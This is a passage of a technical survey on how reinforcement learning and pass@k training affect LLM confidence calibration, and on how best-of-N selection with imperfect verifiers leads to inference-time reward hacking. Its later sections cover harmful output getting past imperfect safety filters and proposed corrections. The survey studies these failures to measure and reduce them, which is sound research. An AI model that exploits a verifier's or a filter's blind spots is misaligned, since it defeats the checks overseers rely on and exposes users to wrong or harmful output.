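At k = 1 the generator is badly overconfident, and at k = 8 it is underconfident about its best answer and overconfident about its worst. The k = 8 frequencies still rank answers correctly within a prompt, but not across prompts. Suppose one prompt has two plausible answers with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has four with beliefs of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The ideal generator for k = 8 gives its best answer 51% of the time on the first prompt and 40% on the second. A system that answers only when at least half the samples agree would answer the first prompt and abstain on the second, even though its best answer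 to the second is more likely to be right.

Agreement thresholds also change meaning. With two plausible answers and k = 8, 60% agreement corresponds to a belief of 94%, and 80% agreement to a belief of 99.994%. If a developer kept an 80% threshold from an earlier model, the system would abstain on almost everything.

In principle, the developer could recover the model's beliefs from its answer frequencies. At the optimum, the belief in each answer is proportional to 1/(1 − q)^(k−1), where q is the answer's frequency, and this formula turns the last row of the table back into 60%, 30% and 10%. But with 50 samples, the measured frequency of the first answer has a standard error of seven percentage points. Underestimating the frequency by that much lowers the recovered belief from 60% to about 31%, and overestimating it by that much raises the belief to about 84%. The formula also assumes the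 model is exactly at the optimum, and real models will not be.

### Before and after RLVR

Ordinary RLVR gives a wrong answer zero reward whether the model is unsure or certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how this affects stated confidence. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

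| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR improved ECE on HotpotQA, apparently because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE got worse. In both cases, the stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

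*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems. GRPO raised accuracy by 11 points and lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372, but AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. A lower ECE after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has got better at recognising its mistakes.

The probability a model assigns to its answer's tokens can keep useful information that its stated confidence has lost. In Damani and colleagues' RLVR model, the average probability of the final answer's tokens was poorly calibrated on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.36, but it separated correct from incorrect answers better than any other method they tried, with an AUROC of 0.72. The probabilities were too high because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens were almost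 certain by the time it wrote them.

The usefulness of this kind of confidence also depends on when the system measures it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, used a score based on how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. After reinforcement learning, the score taken before any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it then failed. When the score was averaged over finished solutions instead, voting among only the most confident 10% raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of a version trained by supervised fine-tuning from 59.8% to 54.4%.

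A model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples that 53 people had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of four-option science questions, at least 80% of the larger model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. Ding does not identify the cause, though some of the agreement came from a preference for particular option positions.

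Agreement is still informative in many settings. It rose with accuracy, though weakly, in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that it tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. It seems least reliable on hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, on such problems, neither agreement nor token-level entropy could identify the questions where a vote would help small models.

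### After training for several candidates

Few experiments have measured calibration after training with a pass@k reward. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response, each with a stated confidence. On a version of HotpotQA with even more paragraphs missing, each question had one right answer, so rewarding the model when any of the three answers was right amounted to pass@3.

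Without a reward for calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the top answer was 0.48 after single-answer training and 0.38 after three-answer training. With such a reward, it was lower after single-answer training, at 0.13 compared with 0.31. The three-answer model strongly tended to make its confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three on only 27% of questions. Confidences that add up to 1 would be too high by an average of 24 percentage points per answer. On medical diagnosis and programming, where several answers could be right, three-answer training did not harm the calibration of the top answer.

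These candidates came from one response, so each could depend on the others, and the experiment does not show what happens to the frequencies of independent samples. We can therefore only infer how PKPO and similar methods affect agreement. If RLVR pushes a model towards the k = 1 row of the table, training with k = 2 or 3 might improve the calibration of agreement by accident, and a larger k might then make the model underconfident. Stated confidence, however, could become too high if pass@k training lowers pass@1, as in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, and the model keeps stating the same confidence as before.

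### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), makes the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty for its error:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right. Not every penalty works. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is 60% likely to be right earns −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

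RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, where accuracy fell by less than a point, and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. With RLCR, weighting each vote by its stated confidence was also more accurate than an ordinary vote or choosing the most confident answer.

In the example with three answers, RLCR's expected rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the ideal model always gives the first answer and states 60% confidence. That confidence is accurate, but how often the model gives an answer doesn't show how likely the answer is to be correct. Extra samples don't help an exact checker either, because they all contain the same answer. A developer who wants varied candidates with accurate confidences would have to reward variety and accuracy separately.

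Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, provides the separation by rewarding the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It rewards the confidence tokens for being close to a target that mixes the answer's own correctness with the share of correct answers in its group. They wanted to avoid a conflict between accuracy and calibration, which they prove can arise when a model is overconfident and the same probabilities determine both. Average accuracy on the five sets of problems was 60.8% with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR, and ECE was similar, at 0.128 and 0.139. GRPO scored 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state a confidence, so that requirement may explain much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy.

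Replacing DCPO's correctness reward with a pass@k reward seems a natural next step but is untested. If the ideal generator for k = 8 stated its confidence in each candidate accurately, choosing the most confident of eight candidates would be right almost 60% of the time, compared with 42% for a vote and 97% for an exact checker.

The training algorithm can distort confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random events and found that GRPO made them highly overconfident, while two other policy gradient methods did not. GRPO caused this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The closed-form pass@k advantages use the same division, so they may have the same problem. Models that write their confidence as text also tend to use only a handful of values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reads the confidence from the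 probabilities of two dedicated tokens.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards correct samples for agreeing with the rest of the group and wrong samples for disagreeing. For an 8B Llama model, this reduced the average expected calibration error of agreement-based confidence from 0.186 after RLVR to 0.108, but accuracy on the training task fell from 30.8% to 27.0%. Scattering the wrong answers should also help majority voting.

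### Leaving confidence to the verifier

A verifier that estimates each candidate's chance of being right can replace the generator's own confidence. In Damani and colleagues' table, a separate 7B classifier reduced the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.07 without changing its answers. On the other tasks, the classifier only partly corrected the model's calibration. Ma and colleagues used a small network whose only inputs were statistics about the generated tokens, and it reduced ECE on AIME 2024 slightly, from 0.370 to 0.363. The larger classifier took the solution itself as input, which may explain the difference.

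Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B as an "explanatory verifier". It reads a problem and two candidate solutions, writes out its reasoning, and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Training converts a rating v into the probability 0.1 + 0.08v. The reward is the logarithm of this probability if the solution is right, or the logarithm of one minus this probability if it is wrong. The best rating for a solution that is 60% likely to be right is therefore 6.25, and any solution more than 90% likely to be right should get a 10. Before training, the model gave most solutions a 10, and about half were right whatever the rating. After training, the ratings spread out and followed accuracy much more closely.

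The system uses the ratings to decide when to sample again. It starts with two candidates and generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong, stopping when it accepts one or reaches a limit. This was more accurate than a majority vote over the same maximum number of candidates when the limit was low, and similarly accurate with fewer tokens when the limit was high. With a 32B generator on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy with three quarters of the tokens that voting needed. The rule also helps when the generator repeats one wrong answer, because the verifier can reject every copy. Such repetition was common on problems where all 16 attempts failed. Since the rule does not depend on agreement between candidates, it should also work after pass@k training has flattened the generator's answer frequencies.

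However, sampling until the verifier approves an answer can worsen the verifier's calibration. Suppose it approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator has p = 0.9 on half the prompts and p = 0.1 on the rest. With one sample per prompt, approved answers are right 90% of the time. If the system samples until approval, they are right only 74% of the time, because every hard prompt (p = 0.1) now also ends with an approved answer.

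*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a similar shift between easy and hard problems. On the full training set, its verifier was slightly underconfident. On the hard problems, it still ranked answers well (AUROC 0.89) but gave them an average probability of 0.28 of being right, though only 17% were.

The number of attempts can help correct for this. In the example, an answer approved on the first attempt is right 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the second attempt and 59% for the third. A system that reports the verifier's score without counting the rejected candidates would show the same confidence in all three.

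## When the selector is faulty or replaced

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a generator is right half the time, 95% of its accepted answers are right. If it is right only 2% of the time, then 1.9% of its samples are right and accepted while 4.9% are wrong and accepted, so only 28% of the accepted answers are right. To get back to 95%, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.1% of wrong answers.

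Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends this calculation to a system that draws N candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones. If the verifier accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, a sample is accepted with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of returning a right answer is

(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is a ceiling that extra samples cannot raise. For the verifier above:

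| p | pass@64 | Ceiling with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 16% |
| 0.02 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Training a model to generate 64 candidates for an exact checker barely rewards raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, because pass@64 is already 99.9% at p = 0.1. With this verifier, the same change would raise the ceiling from 68% to 95%.

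Pass@k training can still be the better choice when the verifier is faulty. Suppose ordinary training leaves p at 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, while pass@64 training leaves it at 0.5 and 0.1. With one sample, the ordinary generator is right 45.5% of the time and the pass@64 generator 30%. With many samples and the faulty verifier, the ordinary generator is right on 58% of prompts and the pass@64 generator on 81%. This is because the verifier's errors reduce accuracy most on prompts where p is lowest, and pass@k training raises p on those prompts.

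### When another attempt isn't worth it

Under this accept-or-reject rule, more samples never lower the chance of returning a right answer to a given prompt. They do raise the chance of returning a wrong one. With p = 0.02:

| Samples | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 36.4% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 27.9% | 72.0% | 0.1% |

Whether 100 samples are better than one depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this by sampling 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of several models, with the original unit tests as the verifier. They counted an accepted program as correct if it also passed HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests. An accepted program scored 1 if it was correct and received a fixed penalty if it was wrong, and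 a run in which no program passed the unit tests scored 0.

When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even when computation carried no penalty. As in the earlier example of sampling until a verifier approves, later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where approval is weaker evidence that a program is right. Errors rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

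If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, returning an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Answers chosen by the verifier in the opening example are that reliable only when p is above about 0.17. If a developer trains for 64 candidates and p ends up near 0.1 on some prompts, it would therefore be better to return no answer on those prompts.

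Weaker models also produced more incorrect programs that passed the tests. For some of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so no number of attempts could bring them up to that accuracy.

### Selecting for inflated scores

Many systems return the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. A high score is due partly to quality and partly to error, and the more candidates a system compares, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

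Random error alone wastes some of the benefit of selection without making the result worse. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, half of the winner's lead in score comes from higher quality, on average. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the top scorer among eight candidates scores 2.0 above average and is 1.0 better, while the top scorer among 100 scores 3.5 above average and is 1.8 better.

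Selector errors do more harm when they are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. In an earlier example, 5% of answers were wrong but outscored every right one, and accuracy fell from 50% with one sample to 19% with 32. Iyengar proves that, in general, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the very highest-scoring ones as the number of samples grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of this decline. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used those to select. The true score of the selected answer first rose and then fell, following

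gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here α and β depend on the selecting model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with N, the gain also declines slowly as N increases. If it peaks at 10 samples, it reaches zero at about 740. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

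Larger selecting models and more training data both gave better true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment produced no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Changing the generator's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. The "true" score also came from a model, so the experiment shows how selection exploits disagreement between two models. People might have judged the answers differently.

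Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. A single peak would make the best N easy to find. However, the theorem as stated is too general, because it allows quality to vary with score in any way. Suppose an answer at score percentile u, from 0 to 1, has quality 2.8u − 5u² + 2.6u³, which rises, falls and rises again. Best-of-N quality then rises until N = 2, falls until N = 11 and rises again. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is also too strong, since the theorem allows quality to improve steadily.

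A verifier's average error can hide the problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most about

C/N + √(N × ε²)

leaving out constants and a logarithm. C is large if the generator rarely gives the good answers, and ε² is the verifier's average squared error on the generator's own answers. More samples shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it gives a worthless answer, which the generator produces once in 1,000 samples, the top score of 1 instead of 0. Its ε² is only 0.001. That answer turns up in 1% of sets of 10 samples but in 63% of sets of 1,000, and whenever it does, it can win.

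Training for many candidates should reduce C by making rare right answers more common. But it also changes which answers the generator gives, so a value of ε² measured before training may no longer apply.

More samples can still help on average with a faulty verifier. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot-control model on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. The verifier simulated each candidate action for a few steps and scored the outcome. It had one of three faults: errors of about 10 centimetres in object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. Going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered rule violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, the figures were 49.8%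 and 4.5%.

Some results clearly reversed the average trend. On the hardest tasks involving people, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. The researchers chose these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and each percentage comes from 50 attempts.

### Proposed corrections

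The simplest correction is to stop at the best number of candidates, N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune estimates this number from a sample of answers that have both verifier scores and true scores, so the developer needs some trustworthy judgments but only has to collect them once.

Soft selection keeps N large but picks candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is nearly uniform when λ is small and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a verifier they had made wrong about only its top 5% of answers, and a well-chosen λ raised true quality by about 10% once N reached 50. For Khattar and colleagues' robot, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with the under-responsive arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% with the over-responsive one, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% with position errors. Each robot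 result uses the best of several settings, and no single setting was best for every fault.

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a threshold score and picks among the candidates above it, each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. If 90 of 100 candidates score 0.5, nine score 0.8 and one is wrongly scored 1, best-of-100 always picks the wrongly scored one. With its caution setting at 0.02, InferenceTimePessimism sets the threshold at 0.62 and picks that candidate about 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable setting, the method's guaranteed performance does not get worse as N, the number of candidates, grows. In practice it often did no better than best-of-N when the reward model was good.

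*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers. It trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the generator's typical answers. When the network predicts these features badly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared error from the answer's score. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 samples rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. The penalty can work against training for variety, because a rare but correct approach also looks unusual. After training for variety, a developer would at least need to retrain the network on the new generator's answers.

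Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by more than the rate for right ones. Suppose each judge accepts any right answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that 30% of wrong answers are convincing enough to pass 80% of the time, and the rest always fail. Moving from one judge to a majority of three raises acceptance of right answers from 90% to 97% and of wrong ones from 24% to 27%, a larger proportional increase. Real judges met the condition for a lower ceiling on MATH but not on the GPQA science questions.

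Iyengar proposes measuring these error rates on a small labelled pilot before deciding how to divide computation between generating samples and checking them. On unseen tasks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

Sometimes a system can verify only parts of an answer. A description of a medical scan might correctly name the type of scan but report a finding that isn't there. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the candidates into claims and records which candidates assert or deny each one. A check on one claim can then raise some candidates' scores and lower others'. Checks are limited, so the system runs the ones most likely to change its choice. A claim that all the leading candidates share is therefore not worth checking, even if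 it is important.

Sharing checks across candidates can greatly reduce the work. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six exact checks identify the right one, whereas checking candidates one at a time takes about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Real candidates rarely form such a neat set. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four collections of medical image questions, with 16 candidates per question. It could correct some of best-of-N's failures when the checks were reliable and separated the leading candidates, but it did not help everywhere. The share of questions with at least one right candidate ranged from 61.5% to 82.1% across the collections, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach with those candidates.

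### Replacing the selector

A developer may replace the verifier but keep the same task. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the verifier by pairing one small generator, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single sample when each reward model chose among 8,192 candidates. The MMLU results cover only that benchmark's mathematics and chemistry questions.

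| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The same candidates could lead to a large gain or a loss, depending on the selector. The largest reward model was not the best on MMLU or MATH, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing a replacement. The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six points on MMLU and MATH.

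A developer may instead keep the verifier and use it on new kinds of prompt. Yu and colleagues used the OASST reward model to select answers from a 3B Llama model on three collections of prompts, including BBH-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Prompts | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Typicality alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
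| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

On BBH-Hard, selection eliminated nearly all of the accuracy. The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer whose features the small network predicts best. This method did better than the reward model on all three collections. Adding the reward model's score to it raised accuracy slightly on GSM8K but lowered it to 10.1% on MATH and 11.0% on BBH-Hard. The collections differ in difficulty and format as well as subject, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss on BBH-Hard came from unfamiliar prompts.

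The third possibility is that users apply a stricter standard than the selector did. Stroebl and colleagues measured this directly by comparing ordinary and extended unit tests. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted every number to a whole number passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones. The wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests were also less readable than the right ones and followed naming instructions less often. A system that selects on tests alone can therefore fall short of a standard that includes code quality, even if the tests are thorough.

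None of these comparisons used a generator trained to work with a selector, so they measure how changing the selector affects an ordinary model. For generators that were trained this way, the closest evidence is Chow and colleagues' finding that a generator did best with the verifier used in its training. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that most research on best-of-N assumes an accurate verifier.

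### What rejected candidates cost

Pass@k gives a set with one right answer and seven wrong ones the same reward as a set of eight right answers. That is reasonable when the wrong answers are text that nobody will see, but not when each candidate is an action, such as sending an email or changing a database, and the system can only learn whether it worked by carrying it out.

Suppose an agent tries up to k times and stops at its first success. With p = 0.1 and k = 8, it succeeds 57% of the time and makes 5.1 failed attempts on average. If each failure costs c and a success is worth 1, the expected value is

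pass@k × (1 − c(1 − p)/p)

so trying is worthwhile only if c is less than p/(1 − p), whatever the value of k. At p = 0.5, a failure can cost as much as a success is worth. At p = 0.1 the limit is one ninth, and at p = 0.02 it is one forty-ninth.

Training could take this cost into account. If the agent carries out all k attempts, the objective becomes pass@k minus c × k(1 − p), and its gradient is

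(k(1 − p)^(k−1) + ck) × ∇p

The added term, ck × ∇p, is the ordinary pass@1 gradient times a constant. With k = 8 and c = 0.05, it raises the weight on a prompt with p = 0.9 from almost zero to 0.4, so the generator keeps learning to succeed on the first attempt.

In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 robot verifiers, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that one wrong action can ruin a task or damage the hardware, so the check often has to come before the outcome is known. Trials on real robots also take time, which limits how many a developer can run. Khattar and colleagues avoided these problems by scoring candidates in simulation and executing only the chosen action. Stroebl and colleagues likewise counted no penalty for rejected programs.

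If training relies on an output filter to block harmful text before users see it, the generator may produce more harmful text, and an imperfect filter will let more of it through. Suppose a filter passes 95% of harmless answers and 5% of harmful ones, and the system samples until something passes. If 1% of the generator's answers are harmful, about one user in 1,900 sees a harmful one. If that share rises to 20%, about one user in 77 does.

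The effect of a faulty filter depends largely on what training penalises. Penalising harmful text that gets past the filter would teach the generator to avoid the filter's blind spots, much as Chow and colleagues' method does with a verifier. If training penalises only the text that the filter flags, harmful text that the filter misses goes unpenalised and may become more common. These effects are predictions, because none of the experiments described here trained a language model on the assumption that a filter would remove its harmful answers. Balashankar and colleagues' worst-of-N training assumes the opposite, that an attacker will pick out the most harmful answer.

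Khattar and colleagues' robot experiment provides the closest measurement of a filter that misses harm. They used a rule that discards every action the verifier predicts to be unsafe, then picks the most useful of the rest. When there were errors in object positions, the rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Part of that rise may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, because the researchers left those out of the 5-candidate count. No rule that uses only the verifier's predictions could have removed the remaining unsafe actions, because the verifier had predicted that they were all safe.
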